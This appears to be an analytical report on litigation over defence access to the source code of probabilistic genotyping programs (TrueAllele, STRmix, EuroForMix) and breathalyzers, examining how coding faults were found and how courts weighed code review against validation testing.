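Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, which had filed Upturn's brief, welcomed *Pickett* as a victory for defendants' rights in *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). On 4 March 2021, three days after the protective order, the New Jersey Supreme Court put the ruling on hold while the state sought permission to appeal. Cybergenetics' list shows a motion for that permission on 22 March and nothing after it. Its entry for *Watson* ends with the protective order that a Virginia judge issued sixteen months after ordering production in 2019. Neither entry records whether an expert read the code, what the expert found or how the prosecution ended.

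In *Ellis*, a protective order was in place by January 2022, almost a year after Ambrose's ruling, and defence experts then reviewed code under it. Ellis pleaded guilty. The plea reveals little about the code, since a defendant may plead guilty because a review found nothing, because the offer was good, or because of other evidence. One of the experts later testified for Hunter Anderson, and the appeals court in that case drew a conclusion from what the expert did not say.

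### United States v. Anderson

Anderson's appeal was largely about whether TrueAllele can be tested. Bove held that it can, by running it on mixtures of DNA from known people. Under Daubert, the defence needed a fair chance to prove the program wrong. Bove thought it had that chance even without the source code, given the material it had received, which included a computer running TrueAllele and thousands of DNA profiles.

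Cybergenetics had also run the data from the gun through five programs that it did not develop. Each produced a likelihood ratio similar to TrueAllele's 11.5 trillion, and the government gave the results to the defence. This is the best evidence in the case that the figure did not come from a coding error, since five other programs are unlikely to contain the same error. They could share a mistaken assumption, such as the wrong number of contributors, but reading TrueAllele's code would not settle that either. The comparison also partly provides the independent recalculation that Bellovin and colleagues would accept in place of source code, though its main weakness is that Cybergenetics ran it.

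The government also cited 42 validation studies. Eight were peer-reviewed, and Perlin had co-written seven of those. Bove thought his involvement mattered little, because the journals' reviewers were anonymous and independent. One of the studies covered mixtures of up to ten people, which are harder to analyse than the sample from the gun. Another, which Perlin conducted with Virginia's state laboratory in 2014, found a false positive rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, Perlin put the chance of a false positive at about one in 146 trillion. Nobody could run enough tests to observe a rate that low, so he must have calculated it from the model's behaviour. The calculation is reliable only if the program implements the model correctly, which was the point in dispute.

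Some of Bove's other reasons are weaker. He wrote that the defence could have compared the change log with the source code of the other programs, which is easy to obtain. That might show how other developers solved a problem, but it would not reveal an unnoticed error in TrueAllele. He also noted that prosecutors must hand over evidence favourable to the defence that the prosecution team holds. This helps a defendant only if the prosecution has the code or a court counts the vendor as part of the prosecution team.

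The defence apparently never used the computer. Cybergenetics' *US v. Anderson* (2024) reports that the defence refused to test the software. This is the winning side's account, but Bove's opinion does not mention any defence test results either. Defence lawyers can have good reasons to avoid a test that might confirm the evidence against their client. Still, a court will find it hard to accept that only the code can reveal a fault if nobody has looked for one by testing the software.

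### What the expert's silence is worth

Anderson's lawyers argued that software contains, on average, a certain number of errors per thousand lines of code. Bove replied that they had not connected this average to TrueAllele, although one of their experts had reviewed its code in *Ellis*. At the Daubert hearing the expert identified no problems from that review, and the defence did not ask the court in *Ellis* to release him from the protective order so that he could describe any he had found. Bove thought this further showed that the demand for the entire code had no merit.

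Bove's ruling is defensible on the record before him, but it is weak evidence about the code, partly for reasons given in his own footnote. The expert had wanted more access than he received, so he may not have seen the parts where a fault would matter. He was also bound by the order. If its terms resembled those in *Pickett*, he could not have told Anderson's lawyers what he had found, and they would have had to decide whether to seek his release from it without knowing whether that was worthwhile.

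The reasoning behind a likelihood ratio also applies to his silence. Suppose an expert with full access and freedom to speak would report a serious fault nine times out of ten. The probability of his silence would then be 0.1 if the code had such a fault and about 1 if it did not, so his silence would cut the odds of a fault to a tenth. If partial access and the protective order reduced his chance of finding and reporting the fault to two in ten, the probability of silence given a fault would rise to 0.8, and his silence would cut the odds by only a fifth. These figures are invented, but they show how much the terms of access affect what a court can infer from an expert's silence.

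The expert's silence is still some evidence that he found no grave fault. Courts can lift protective orders, as Judge Caproni did for FST when ProPublica asked, and an expert who knew of such a fault would have had a strong motive to seek release, or at least to urge the lawyers to do so. Nobody asked for this order to be lifted. A court that wanted to know more could have protected the trade secret by having the expert testify in a closed hearing, or by asking the judge in *Ellis* to let him state only whether he had found any fault that changes results.

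### Georgia's refusal in State v. Deeds

When Georgia prosecutors were seeking the death penalty against Royheem Deeds, Judge Sarah Wall ruled that the code was material to his defence and issued a subpoena for it. She cited the higher standard of reliability in death penalty cases. Because Cybergenetics is in Pennsylvania, a court in Allegheny County had to review the subpoena, which it quashed. Prosecutors later withdrew their request for the death penalty. In *Order on Defense Motion #123* (2026), issued a month before *Anderson*, Wall held that TrueAllele could be validated without the code and that the results were admissible. The lower stakes had no bearing on the program's accuracy, but they were not her only reason, since she had also heard several days of testimony in the meantime.

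Her companion ruling, the *Order Regarding TrueAllele Admissibility*, relied mainly on the state laboratory's own work. Over more than two years, its analysts had run four validation studies, with tens of thousands of tests on known samples, and found a false inclusion rate of 0.003%. This is better evidence than the vendor's studies, although the laboratory also produces evidence for prosecutors. But the laboratory had never validated TrueAllele on a sample as small as the one in the case, a swab from a sandal with about 15 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, for which TrueAllele gave a ratio of about one million. Wall noted that the amount was above the laboratory's minimum of 10 picograms and that the laboratory had tested small samples when validating other parts of the process. More tests at 15 picograms would have addressed that gap more directly than reviewing the source code.

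Wall gave no weight to Adams, who testified for Deeds. She found him biased and criticized him for not testing the program or asking the company to let him review the code. The second criticism is somewhat unfair, since a Pennsylvania court had quashed her own subpoena for the code. But the company had offered inspections on its own terms in New Jersey, and Adams could have tried to arrange one.

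*Deeds* and *Pickett* differ partly in whom the judges held responsible for producing the code. In *Pickett*, the New Jersey court ordered the state to produce it because the state had chosen to rely on Perlin's program. Wall held that Georgia's prosecutors did not possess the code and so had no duty to hand it over, which left Deeds to seek it from a company in another state. Cybergenetics' list includes four prosecutions in Allegheny County itself, and the trial judge refused access in all four.

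## STRmix: fifteen logged coding faults and how they were found

The developers of STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, publish a list of known coding faults and let defence experts read the source code under a confidentiality agreement. STRmix's record is therefore the best available evidence on whether reading code finds faults that other methods miss.

John Buckleton, a forensic scientist at New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research (ESR), and Duncan Taylor of Forensic Science South Australia developed STRmix for laboratories in their two countries. Buckleton testified in *State v. Caneiro*, a New Jersey murder case, that they did so because TrueAllele licences were too expensive. The trial judge's *Findings and Conclusions of the Court* (Lemieux, 2025) sets out his testimony at length. By November 2024, 89 American laboratory systems were using STRmix, according to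 the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office (2025), which brought the case.

An analyst gives STRmix the measured peaks from a sample and an estimate of how many people contributed. The program then searches for explanations of the peaks using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a form of guided trial and error. It repeatedly proposes a genotype for each contributor, along with how much DNA each left and how badly it had degraded, and checks how well the proposal fits the peaks. Eight of these searches run at once. After an initial phase of 100,000 accepted steps, which only gets the search to a plausible region, the program counts how often it visits each combination of genotypes. It converts the counts into weights and uses them to calculate the likelihood ratio. Because the steps depend on random numbers, two runs on the same data usually give slightly different ratios, so a small discrepancy is not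 by itself evidence of a fault.

### The list and the tally

The public list kept by STRmix, last updated in May 2024, has thirteen numbered entries covering fifteen faults that affect the reported ratio (one entry describes three). Most had small effects, but one could have made a true contributor look excluded. Buckleton and colleagues counted how people had found the first fourteen:

| | Users | Developers |
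|---|---|---|
| Noticed an odd result in use | 2 | 1 |
| Recalculated intermediate results | 3 | 8 |

Nobody found a fault by reviewing the code, or in the course of a court case.

STRmix prints the intermediate values behind a ratio, so someone can recalculate a step separately and look for a mismatch. Steven Myers, of the California Department of Justice, found three faults by reproducing the program's calculations in Excel. These are presumably the three that the table attributes to a user.

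Some of the methods in the tally had been used far more than others. Dozens of laboratories ran STRmix on casework and its developers checked each new version, whereas outsiders had inspected the code only three times by February 2021. In STRmix's reply to the *Pickett* briefs, published that month, the developers said that none of the inspections had detected a fault affecting performance, although some faults were present at the time. Those misses count against code review, but they are weak evidence about what a longer review would find.

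Confidentiality also limits what the tally can include. Nathaniel Adams also read STRmix's code, for a Washington State case, *State v. Fair*. He testified that he had learned important things about how the program worked that he could not have learned elsewhere, but a protective order kept him from saying what they were. The judge wrote that Adams had identified potential issues that "negatively affected the functioning of the software". The developers object that he never said this, and the testimony they quote supports their objection. Outsiders cannot tell whether Adams found a fault that the tally omits or only design choices that he disliked.

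### The Queensland fault

The best-known entry on the list began in December 2014, when staff at Queensland Health in Australia were working on a mixture from three people, one of whom they had assumed to be a contributor. An ordinary run of STRmix and a database search gave slightly different ratios for the same individual, although the two should have agreed.

The fault behind this affected only mixtures that the analyst had attributed to three or four people, including one assumed known contributor, and only when an unknown contributor could share that known person's profile. This could happen when an analyst entered too many contributors. The developers had inadvertently encouraged that by suggesting that it was safer to overestimate the number than to underestimate it. They had thought this combination of conditions unlikely and had not specifically tested it. They released a corrected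 version within two weeks.

The fault potentially affected 60 cases in Queensland. Buckleton and colleagues report that the ratio stayed the same in 37 of them and changed in 23, for which the laboratory issued new statements. In their 2021 reply, the developers count 24 amended statements and add that the reported ratio did not change in some of these, because Australian laboratories report no ratio above 100 billion. In the murder case that a newspaper had featured, the old and new statements apparently gave the same figure. The developers say that every statement was amended before its case reached court.

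A statement from STRmix (2016) covers the other laboratories. In South Australia, 15 of about 17,000 calculations had met the conditions for the fault, and in New Zealand 7 of about 3,700 profiles needed further review. South Australia reissued five statements containing six ratios. Converted from logarithms, they changed as follows:

| Before the repair | After |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1 |
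| 10 | 6 |
| 25 | 16 |
| 13 million | 500,000 |
| 16 billion | 2 billion |

Ordinary variation between runs accounts for part of these differences. But all 22 results from the two countries moved in the defendant's favour, so the fault had overstated the evidence in these cases. The developers say it could also understate evidence. They know of no false inclusion that resulted, but one ratio fell from 2 (very weak support) to 1 (no support).

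This response was much fuller than the one New York's laboratory made to criticism of FST. Users found the error, the developers identified and corrected its cause, and laboratories reviewed old cases and issued new statements. The laboratories needed a working copy of the program and thousands of old case files, which no single defendant has, but nobody outside the development team needed the source code.

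### Whether a reader could have seen the faults

Taylor, Bright and Buckleton, all STRmix developers, argued in *A “Source” of Error* (2017) that it would be "nearly impossible" to identify subtle errors by viewing code. Buckleton and colleagues later applied the same argument to the Queensland fault. It is plausible in that case, because a reader would have had to work out how the code handled a set of circumstances that its developers had thought too unlikely to test.

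Two other entries on the list are harder to reconcile with the claim. One concerns random numbers. A program usually generates these by a fixed rule from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Versions of STRmix before 2.3.07 computed the seed by multiplying the day of the month, hour, minute and second at which the program started. Between midnight and one o'clock the hour is 0, so the seed was 0 and every analysis started in that hour used the same sequence.

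A careful programmer could have spotted this fault without knowing anything about DNA, by asking what happens when one of the multiplied clock values is zero. The same reader might have noticed something the list omits: if the code worked as the entry describes, the seed would also be zero in the first minute of every hour and the first second of every minute, or about 7% of the day in all. An ordinary test would probably miss the fault, because each result looks normal on its own. The harm was small, since a repeated seed does not normally bias a ratio, but it can make two runs of the same sample give identical results when an analyst is relying on the second to check the first.

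The other entry concerns a counter of the steps in an analysis. STRmix is written in Java, where the usual integer type has a maximum of 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that produces a large negative number. In some versions, a very long analysis could take more steps than this. Most affected runs stopped with an error message, but a few finished with the wrong weights and so a wrong ratio, typically too low. This is the fault that could have excluded a true contributor, although the developers say the program's diagnostics should have alerted the analyst.

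Reviewers also know to look for this kind of mistake, and a test would have to run for more than two billion steps to reveal it. Version 2.0 had the fault. The developers removed it in the 2.3 series but accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient, and it remained from version 2.4 to 2.7.0. Anyone comparing the code before and after that change could have seen that the protection was gone.

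The developers' claim therefore seems right about faults in how the code handles the genetics, but wrong about ordinary programming mistakes. Buckleton and colleagues partly concede this. Among the faults they survey, in DNA software and elsewhere, they name two that a code review could have found: the locus rule in FST and a predictable random number generator in Kerberos, a widely used security program. A reader who could have caught that generator could probably have caught STRmix's seed too. In this small sample, however, the faults that were easiest to spot in the code rarely changed a likelihood ratio.

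### Open-source programs

If secrecy were the main obstacle to finding faults, programs with public code should do better. EuroForMix does the same job as STRmix, and anyone can download its source code. Some developers of each program ran both on the same set of DNA mixtures from known people. For one contributor to a four-person mixture, STRmix calculated that the data were about 60 quintillion times more probable if that person had contributed than if they had not (a log10 likelihood ratio of 19.79). EuroForMix calculated that the data were about 56 times less probable if the person had contributed (-1.75).

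The researchers then went through the mixture locus by locus. The largest gap was at the locus SE33, where EuroForMix's result counted against the contributor by nearly 600,000 to 1. The peaks there were clear enough for a person to read the genotype by eye, so the researchers could work out that the ratio should have been about 155 in the contributor's favour. This is a partial exception to the argument in *Pickett* that a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against, because only one ratio is possible under the model when the data at a locus fit only one genotype.

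Bleka traced the fault to how EuroForMix handles stutter, the small false peaks that appear next to real ones when DNA is copied in the laboratory. The program keeps an index that links each allele to any other whose position its stutter could occupy. It always added an extra entry to this index for a placeholder representing all the alleles not seen in the mixture. If the mixture contained every allele in the frequency table for that locus, there was no placeholder, and the extra entry disrupted the calculation.

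After Bleka repaired the program, the researchers compared the old and new versions on thirteen four-person mixtures. The ratio changed by more than a thousandfold in 9 of 52 comparisons with true contributors and in 718 of 3,198 with non-contributors. These errors were far larger than those known from the Queensland fault, and the code had been public throughout. Buckleton and colleagues could not find the fault even after someone pointed them to the right part of the code, and Bleka had to write them a simplified version.

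Their conclusion that only the developer could have diagnosed the fault goes too far. Buckleton trained as a chemist and had not written code for decades, so his difficulty is weak evidence of what a professional reviewer would see, though nobody had given one a reason to look.

Lab Retriever, a simpler open-source program, had faults that were much easier to find. Buckleton and colleagues worked with one of its developers, Keith Inman, to reproduce its ratio for the easiest kind of sample, a complete profile from one person. They found that some of the allele frequencies supplied with the program were wrong, and that it treated any probability of dropout (an allele failing to appear) below 5% as 5%. The effects tended to be small, and the faults were corrected immediately. Large open-source projects such as Linux have thousands of contributors, but few people have both the skill and the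 motive to read forensic software. Defence experts have the motive because lawyers pay them to examine it.

### The terms of access for the defence

STRmix's developers say that defendants should have access to the source code, and that the dispute should be about the conditions. They require experts to sign a confidentiality agreement and read the code under supervision. The template, STRmix's *NonDisclosure and Confidentiality Agreement* (2020), limits access to one pending case and one version of the program, and has a space for listing any earlier agreements the reader has signed. The developers reject the terms some defence analysts want, which would let analysts read the code at their own desks, with no time limit and no personal penalty for a leak.

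Experts can also have an executable, with manuals, for a renewable 60-day period, which is more than New York's laboratory offered for FST. Buckleton and colleagues point out that the executable allows as much testing as the defence wants or can afford. For a fault like Queensland's, it would be more useful than the code. But STRmix's *Evaluation Software License Agreement* (2024) lets experts use the program only for the criminal case they are working on. That makes it difficult to follow up a suspicion from one case in the next, which is how people would usually track down a rare fault.

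The restrictions continue after the review ends. Adams, who had done most of the outside reviews of STRmix, testified in *Caneiro* that he could not discuss them, even to correct misleading accounts. The defendant's lawyer, Lerer (2025), in *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, attributed this to the protective orders Adams had signed and to "the threat of lawsuits by ESR". People were citing the reviews as evidence that the program was reliable, although Adams thought their limits had made them ineffective. He turned down paid work on another version because he felt "complicit".

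### The code reviews in State v. Caneiro

Prosecutors charged Paul Caneiro with murdering a couple and their two children in Colts Neck, New Jersey, in November 2018. A private laboratory, Bode Technology, analysed evidence with version 2.5.11 of STRmix, and the state police used version 2.8.0 on two samples. *Pickett* had made code review possible in New Jersey, and the defence examined both versions.

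Adams had three days with version 2.5.11 in November 2022. He had expected to build a running copy from the code and watch it work, but he couldn't because he lacked a licence file. He therefore could not confirm that he was reading the version Bode had used. Paul Martin, a computer scientist who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, looked at both versions. The defence had hired him to assess their general quality. He said he had "surfed" across the code, reading only some parts in detail, and had not been hunting for bugs. Neither followed a sample through the program step by step.

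Lerer argued that the reviews were limited, regardless of who was to blame. Lemieux mostly blamed the defence. Martin had asked ESR for help with a problem and got it. Adams had let eight months pass before submitting his report and, in the judge's view, had never asked ESR for help. Adams said he had raised his difficulties with ESR's local lawyers, but documents apparently from those lawyers contradicted him.

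The defence conceded that its experts had found no bugs in either version, and Martin called the code "quite good". The concession can only have meant that the experts found nothing new, because STRmix's own list includes known faults in both versions. Version 2.5.11 had the counter fault and another that could penalise a duplicated peak twice. Version 2.8.0 had a minor fault in a function for samples with an uncertain number of contributors.

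Martin came close to identifying one of the known faults. He noticed that version 2.5.11 lacked SafeMath, a function in version 2.8.0 that checks whether a number is too large for the space allotted to it, and he worried that the older version did not anticipate such errors. The counter needed this kind of protection. Martin could have read about the fault on the public list beforehand, so this is not clear evidence that he discovered the weakness by reading the code. But it shows that even a cursory review can identify a relevant weakness.

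After Adams complained in an earlier review that no document set out what STRmix was required to do, Buckleton wrote one.

### The case for independent verification and validation

The defence's main argument was that STRmix needed independent verification and validation before a court could call it reliable, whether or not anyone had found a fault. Adams, Martin and Mats Heimdahl, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, all made this argument. Verification means testing a program against written requirements and recording which test covers which requirement. Validation means checking that the program meets the needs of the people it affects, including defendants.

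The leading standard, IEEE 1012 from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sorts programs into four levels by how much harm a failure could do. At the most demanding level, the people who check the program must be separate from those who wrote it, report to different managers and have a budget the developer does not control. Adams put STRmix at this level because a wrong result could deprive someone of liberty or life.

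The prosecution cited the amount of testing. Buckleton estimated that he and his colleagues had compared mixtures with known non-contributors more than nine billion times, and had published over 100 million of the results. Lerer replied that software does not fail gradually as machinery does. A crane that can lift 100 pounds can also lift 10, but a program that has handled many samples correctly may fail on the next because that sample follows a different path through the code. Tests on known samples also mostly check whether a ratio falls on the correct side of 1, so a contributor's ratio that should be 10,000 but comes out as 100,000 still passes. The Queensland error was about that large, and testing before release had not caught it.

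The history of the counter fault supports the defence too. When programmers repair a fault, they normally keep a test that will fail if it returns. Martin saw no tests of individual components in version 2.5.11, which contained the fault the developers had already repaired once. He thought independent checking would have caught the missing protection.

The argument is weaker as a rule for admitting evidence. A program can work well even if its developers wrote the requirements afterwards. Adams agreed that STRmix came closer to the standard than any rival program but allowed no "partial credit", so on his view a court would presumably have to exclude every one of these programs. Verification and validation can also take up to half of a program's development budget, which is why Lerer said that a public defender could never do this work in the developer's place. Martin testified that outside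 firms would do it if the developers paid, and the brief names his own employer as one such firm.

### Why the judge admitted the evidence

Lemieux ruled for the prosecution on 6 March 2025, after twelve days of testimony and argument. He found that IEEE 1012 was voluntary and that no regulator treated STRmix as a safety-critical system. He reasoned that when a brake fails or a machine delivers too much radiation, the harm is immediate or already inevitable, whereas a DNA result is first subject to cross-examination and a jury's judgment. This is not a good reason to worry less about coding faults, because a lawyer can expose a wrong figure only if someone suspects it is wrong, and a jury would have no way to notice that a ratio was ten times too high.

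His reasoning about testing is stronger. He found that anyone can check STRmix's output because the program writes out its calculations, and he cited the three faults that Myers had detected this way. Lerer argued that nobody could check the output by hand, citing Buckleton's own testimony that there are too many calculations. Both may be right about different stages, since a person can recalculate a ratio from the weights but cannot feasibly repeat the millions of random steps that produced them.

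Lemieux also compared two analyses of a pair of jeans from Caneiro's home. STRmix had given ratios of 470 sextillion and 2.1 septillion for one person's DNA, and the state police had already linked the same person to the jeans without the software. This agreement is good evidence that STRmix worked on those samples, though the samples were clear enough that an analyst did not need it.

The judge asked Buckleton whether any of the fifteen faults had caused STRmix to wrongly include someone. Buckleton said no, and added that he had no evidence of a false inclusion "of a large nature". That qualification matters because the Queensland fault had produced small overstatements.

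Lemieux was more cautious about code review than the prosecution. He called it a form of peer review and wrote that passing one shows only that "no affirmative proof of unreliability was found". He gave Adams's opinions minimal weight, partly because Adams had hinted at serious flaws from earlier reviews but could not reproduce them. Adams said that confidentiality terms prevented him from describing those flaws. As with the TrueAllele expert in *Anderson*, the court had to judge a reviewer who could not report everything he had seen.

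The defence also made less use of the executable than it could have. Adams was the only one of its five experts with training on STRmix, and Heimdahl had never tried the program. One of Caneiro's lawyers ran it in court with Bode's data and settings and got identical results. This showed that the analysis was reproducible but didn't rule out a coding fault, which would have affected both runs in the same way.

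Lemieux drew on federal decisions that took a similar view. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), an appeals court held that even serious deficiencies in testing do not make a method untestable. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a Minnesota court appointed a neutral special master, who concluded from two validation studies that STRmix could produce accurate results with very low error rates, at least when laboratories used it as they had in those studies. A court could also give such an expert the source code and a working copy of the program, with permission to report any fault that changes results.

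## Breathalyzer code reviews in New Jersey, Minnesota and Washington

In a 2007 dispute over a breathalyzer, New Jersey's supreme court told the manufacturer and the defendants to choose one independent software house to read the device's code. They could not agree on one, and the judge running the hearings said he was not equipped to choose for them, so each side hired its own. Both teams read the same code, and a court went through their findings one by one. Outside experts also read breathalyzer code in Minnesota, where a court tested their claims just as closely, and in Washington, where the review stopped early.

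### New Jersey: the Alcotest 7110

The device was the Alcotest 7110, made by the German company Draeger. It takes two breath samples and measures each one twice, once with infrared light (the IR reading) and once with an electrochemical fuel cell (the EC reading). If the four readings are close enough, the device reports the lowest and drops the third decimal, so 0.079 becomes 0.07. If they are too far apart, it requires a third sample. The legal limit is 0.08, so a difference of 0.001 can decide a case.

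Twenty drivers challenged the device, and the court's ruling, *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), describes how they got its source code. Draeger at first refused to disclose the code under any circumstances. Michael Patrick King, a retired judge, heard four months of evidence without the code and reported in February 2007 that the device was generally reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and the court sent the case back to King so that the defence could have the code reviewed. The court's order, *State v. Chun*, limited the review to whether two versions of the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests. The defendants hired Base One Technologies, and Draeger hired SysTest Labs.

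Base One's analyst, John Wisniewski, found 24 major defects and identified nine that affected results most, according to Kennedy Law's *Software bugs may compromise breath test machine* (2009). DJ Technocrat (2009) reported that Base One wanted the state to stop using the device until the software had been reviewed against proper standards. A much larger figure got more attention and appeared in the headline of Webster (2009), *Secret Breathalyzer Source Code Has 19,400 Errors*. The defence lawyers' own *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code* called these "potential errors".

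A count that large probably came from Lint, a tool that flags suspicious lines in C code without running it. Slashdot's *Court Orders Breathalyzer Code Opened, Reveals Mess* quotes Base One as saying that Lint had flagged three lines in every five. A flag is only a warning. For example, Lint will flag a variable that the program sets but never uses, although it has no effect on any reading. To show that a fault changes results, a reviewer has to describe a breath test for which the device would report the wrong number.

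SysTest agreed with Base One that the code was poorly written and followed no defined standard. The court accepted that the code was complex and wordy but found no evidence that this affected results, and it declined to impose programming standards. Dale Peterson, a security specialist, argued in *Code Quality in Critical Systems* (2009) that functions that are never called are dangerous because a later programmer may reuse code that its author never finished. This risk to future versions is a reason to take the warnings more seriously, and STRmix's counter fault did return during a revision, but it is not evidence that a driver tested in 2006 got a wrong result.

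The court examined four features of the code that might have mattered more, and a fifth problem that had come up before anyone outside Draeger had read it:

| Feature | How it came to light | Could it make a report wrong or invalid? |
|---|---|---|
| Later infrared readings count for more | Code review | No |
| Correction for ageing fuel cells | Draeger's programmer described it | No |
| Detection of severe errors switched off | Hearings on the code | No |
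| Buffer overflow | Draeger's own expert | Yes |
| Doubled tolerance between readings | First hearings, without the code | Yes |

The averaging rule shows how a reviewer can read code correctly and still misjudge it. As a person blows, the device takes an infrared reading every quarter of a second. It averages the first two readings, averages the result with the third, and so on. With four readings, the weights are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so the last one counts most. The court thought this sensible because the last part of a breath comes from deepest in the lungs and best reflects the alcohol in the blood. Base One mistakenly complained that the rule gave the first reading more weight than later ones, in a passage reprinted by Splice Today's *You Broke It!* (2009). Schneier on Security's *Software Problems with a Breath Alcohol Detector* quoted the complaint in May 2009, more than a year after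 the ruling, and called the code terrible.

Both software houses missed the correction for ageing fuel cells. Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible for the New Jersey code, revealed it near the end of his testimony. An old fuel cell reacts slowly, so the device stops measuring before the reaction has finished and reads too low. When a check against a known solution shows this happening, the software raises the EC reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the IR reading. If the IR reading is 0.083 and the EC reading is 0.079, the correction can add 0.001, which brings the EC reading up to the 0.08 limit. The court accepted the correction because the raw figure would have been too low. But Draeger had advertised the two measurements as fully independent, and the correction makes the EC reading depend partly on the IR reading.

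#### The buffer overflow

Draeger's expert, Bruce Geller, found a buffer overflow in the code that handles a third breath sample, meaning that the program put more values into a block of memory than the block could hold. Three samples give six readings, but the code had reserved space for four. The overflow corrupted the EC reading from the second sample. If that reading was the lowest valid one, the device reported the next lowest instead. Shaffer admitted the mistake was his.

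These invented readings show when it would matter:

| Sample | IR | EC |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.105 | 0.104 |
| Second | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.082 | 0.081 |

The first sample is too far from the other two, so the device should ignore it and take the lowest of the remaining four readings. That reading is 0.079, which the device would report as 0.07, below the limit. With the fault, it would take 0.081 and report 0.08, which is enough for a conviction.

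The printed report listed all six readings correctly, so someone who knew the rules could have found the fault by hand. A test with three vapour samples of different strengths could also have revealed it. In practice, only a code review found it, partly because third samples were rare. The device's accuracy on known solutions reassured the court. That accuracy is good evidence against a fault that affects every test, but it provides little evidence about code that runs only when two samples disagree.

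#### The doubled tolerance

Third tests were rare partly because the state had loosened the rule for when they were needed. New Jersey had traditionally required two breath tests to agree within 0.01, but an earlier trial ruling misdescribed this rule in a way that doubled the permitted range. Thomas Brettell, who directed the state police laboratory, knew that the description was mathematically wrong. The state still had Draeger reprogram the device to match it, partly because critics had complained about how often the device needed a third test. In Middlesex County, which used the new version, third tests almost disappeared. With the older version, up to 5% of people might have needed one.

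The software did what the state had asked for, so this was not a coding fault. It probably affected more drivers than the buffer overflow did, and the defence could challenge it without the code. In his first report, King had recommended halving the range. The evidence was Brettell's testimony and a comparison of results from the two versions.

The court required all four readings to fall within 0.005 or 5% of their average, whichever was greater. In one of its examples, the readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. The average is 0.086, so the permitted range runs from 0.081 to 0.091. The reading of 0.080 falls outside that range, so the whole report is invalid.

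#### What the court ordered

In March 2008 the court ruled that Alcotest results were admissible, subject to conditions. For pending cases, prosecutors had to complete a worksheet for every test, either to check the tolerance or to recalculate the result from three samples. If the readings were too far apart, prosecutors could not use the report to prove that a driver was over the limit. Draeger had to fix the overflow, restore the narrower tolerance, turn error detection back on and print the software version on every report. The state had to describe future software changes in enough detail for lawyers to understand them.

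Some drivers' cases must therefore have become weaker, though nobody had measured how often the overflow occurred. The order applied the worksheets to pending cases and to later ones that relied on the old software, but it did not reopen cases that had ended. A calibration failure unrelated to the code later helped a much larger group of New Jersey drivers. It affected more than 20,600 cases, according to New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Appoints Special Master to Manage Cases in Alcotest Decision* (2019).

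The ruling did not give other researchers access to the device. *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test*, by Denbeaux, Kahl and colleagues, describes how Nicholas Snow, an analytical chemist at Seton Hall University, tried to buy an Alcotest for his laboratory in 2008. Draeger refused and told him that the state's approval would make no difference. New Jersey's contract also barred the state from reverse engineering the device. Anyone who wanted to use ordinary testing to look for another fault like the overflow would have had trouble obtaining a device.

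### Minnesota: the Intoxilyzer 5000EN

The Minnesota dispute began in 2006, when a driver named Dale Underdahl asked for the source code of the Intoxilyzer 5000EN. The device was made by CMI, the Kentucky company whose terms of access had defeated a Montana defendant. A trial judge granted the request, and the state's public safety commissioner fought the order up to the Minnesota Supreme Court and lost in 2007. The state then disclosed the code to Underdahl, and other drivers began requesting it.

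Courts ruled inconsistently on these requests. K&L Gates' *State v. Hall* (2009), a law firm's summary of a June 2009 ruling, reports that a state appeals court upheld the denial of one driver's request because he had offered only a "bare assertion" that he needed the code. Two weeks later the same court overturned a denial because another driver had made a "minimally sufficient showing", according to K&L Gates' *Freeman v. Comm'r of Public Safety* (2009). In all, judges granted access in more than 4,200 cases. In January 2010 the supreme court assigned the disputes to one judge, Jerome Abrams, who heard the evidence that December. The supreme court's later ruling, *In Re: Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012), describes the experts' testimony.

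The code ran to more than 1,113 printed pages. The drivers' main reviewer, Computer Forensic Services, concluded after a thorough analysis that the device gave valid alcohol measurements and worked as designed. This badly damaged the drivers' case, and Abrams wrote that the report cast "a large shadow over the hearing". Karl Schubert, who had read the code line by line for the firm, disagreed with its conclusion and testified for the drivers. He objected that the device did not print a margin of error, which he put at about 10% for a reading of 0.08. This objection raises a serious point about how courts use breath tests, but it does not identify a coding fault.

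Another expert, Timothy Black, spent six and a half hours examining the code in Kentucky and then ran his own experiments. He found that the device's check for radio interference responded only to frequencies between 148 and 156 MHz, while mobile phones used about 900 MHz. Abrams gave this finding little weight because Black had documented his tests poorly and a phone would have to be very close to the device to affect it.

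#### Samples wrongly reported as deficient

The fault that mattered affected people who got no reading. The Intoxilyzer accepts a breath only if it meets several conditions, including a volume of at least 1.1 litres, and otherwise reports a "deficient sample". Under Minnesota law, a driver who does not provide two adequate samples has refused the test, which can lead to a separate charge.

In version 240 of the software, a failsafe raised the required volume when someone blew very hard. Patrick Pulju, who maintained the devices and trained officers to use them, testified that the minimum rose by two-thirds, to about 1.8 litres. A driver who blew hard and gave 1.5 litres would therefore have met the published requirement and still failed. An expert in a separate appeal, reported by FindLaw, explained that when a sample fails, the officer tells the driver to blow harder, which raises the required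 volume.

Staff at the state's forensic laboratory did not need the source code to discover this problem, and had been emailing CMI about it since 2006, the year of Underdahl's request. They tested the device and decided that it would reject a good sample only if the person blew "exorbitantly hard". The expert in the appeal reported by FindLaw testified that CMI had identified and fixed the problem, but that the laboratory never installed the corrected version. If he was right, the laboratory's emails and test results would have helped the drivers more than the 1,113 pages of code.

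Abrams ruled that numerical readings were reliable and that drivers could not use the alleged code faults to challenge those readings at their own trials. He excluded deficient-sample reports from the 240 software unless other evidence showed that the sample was deficient. The supreme court upheld both rulings in June 2012, with three justices dissenting. Denning (2013), in *Breath Tests*, judged that the state had mostly won.

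Drivers with a reading over the limit gained only time. Drivers accused of refusing the test did benefit, because the device's output alone was no longer enough to prove refusal. But an officer's testimony that the driver had not blown hard could be enough, and that officer may have been the one urging the driver to blow hard.

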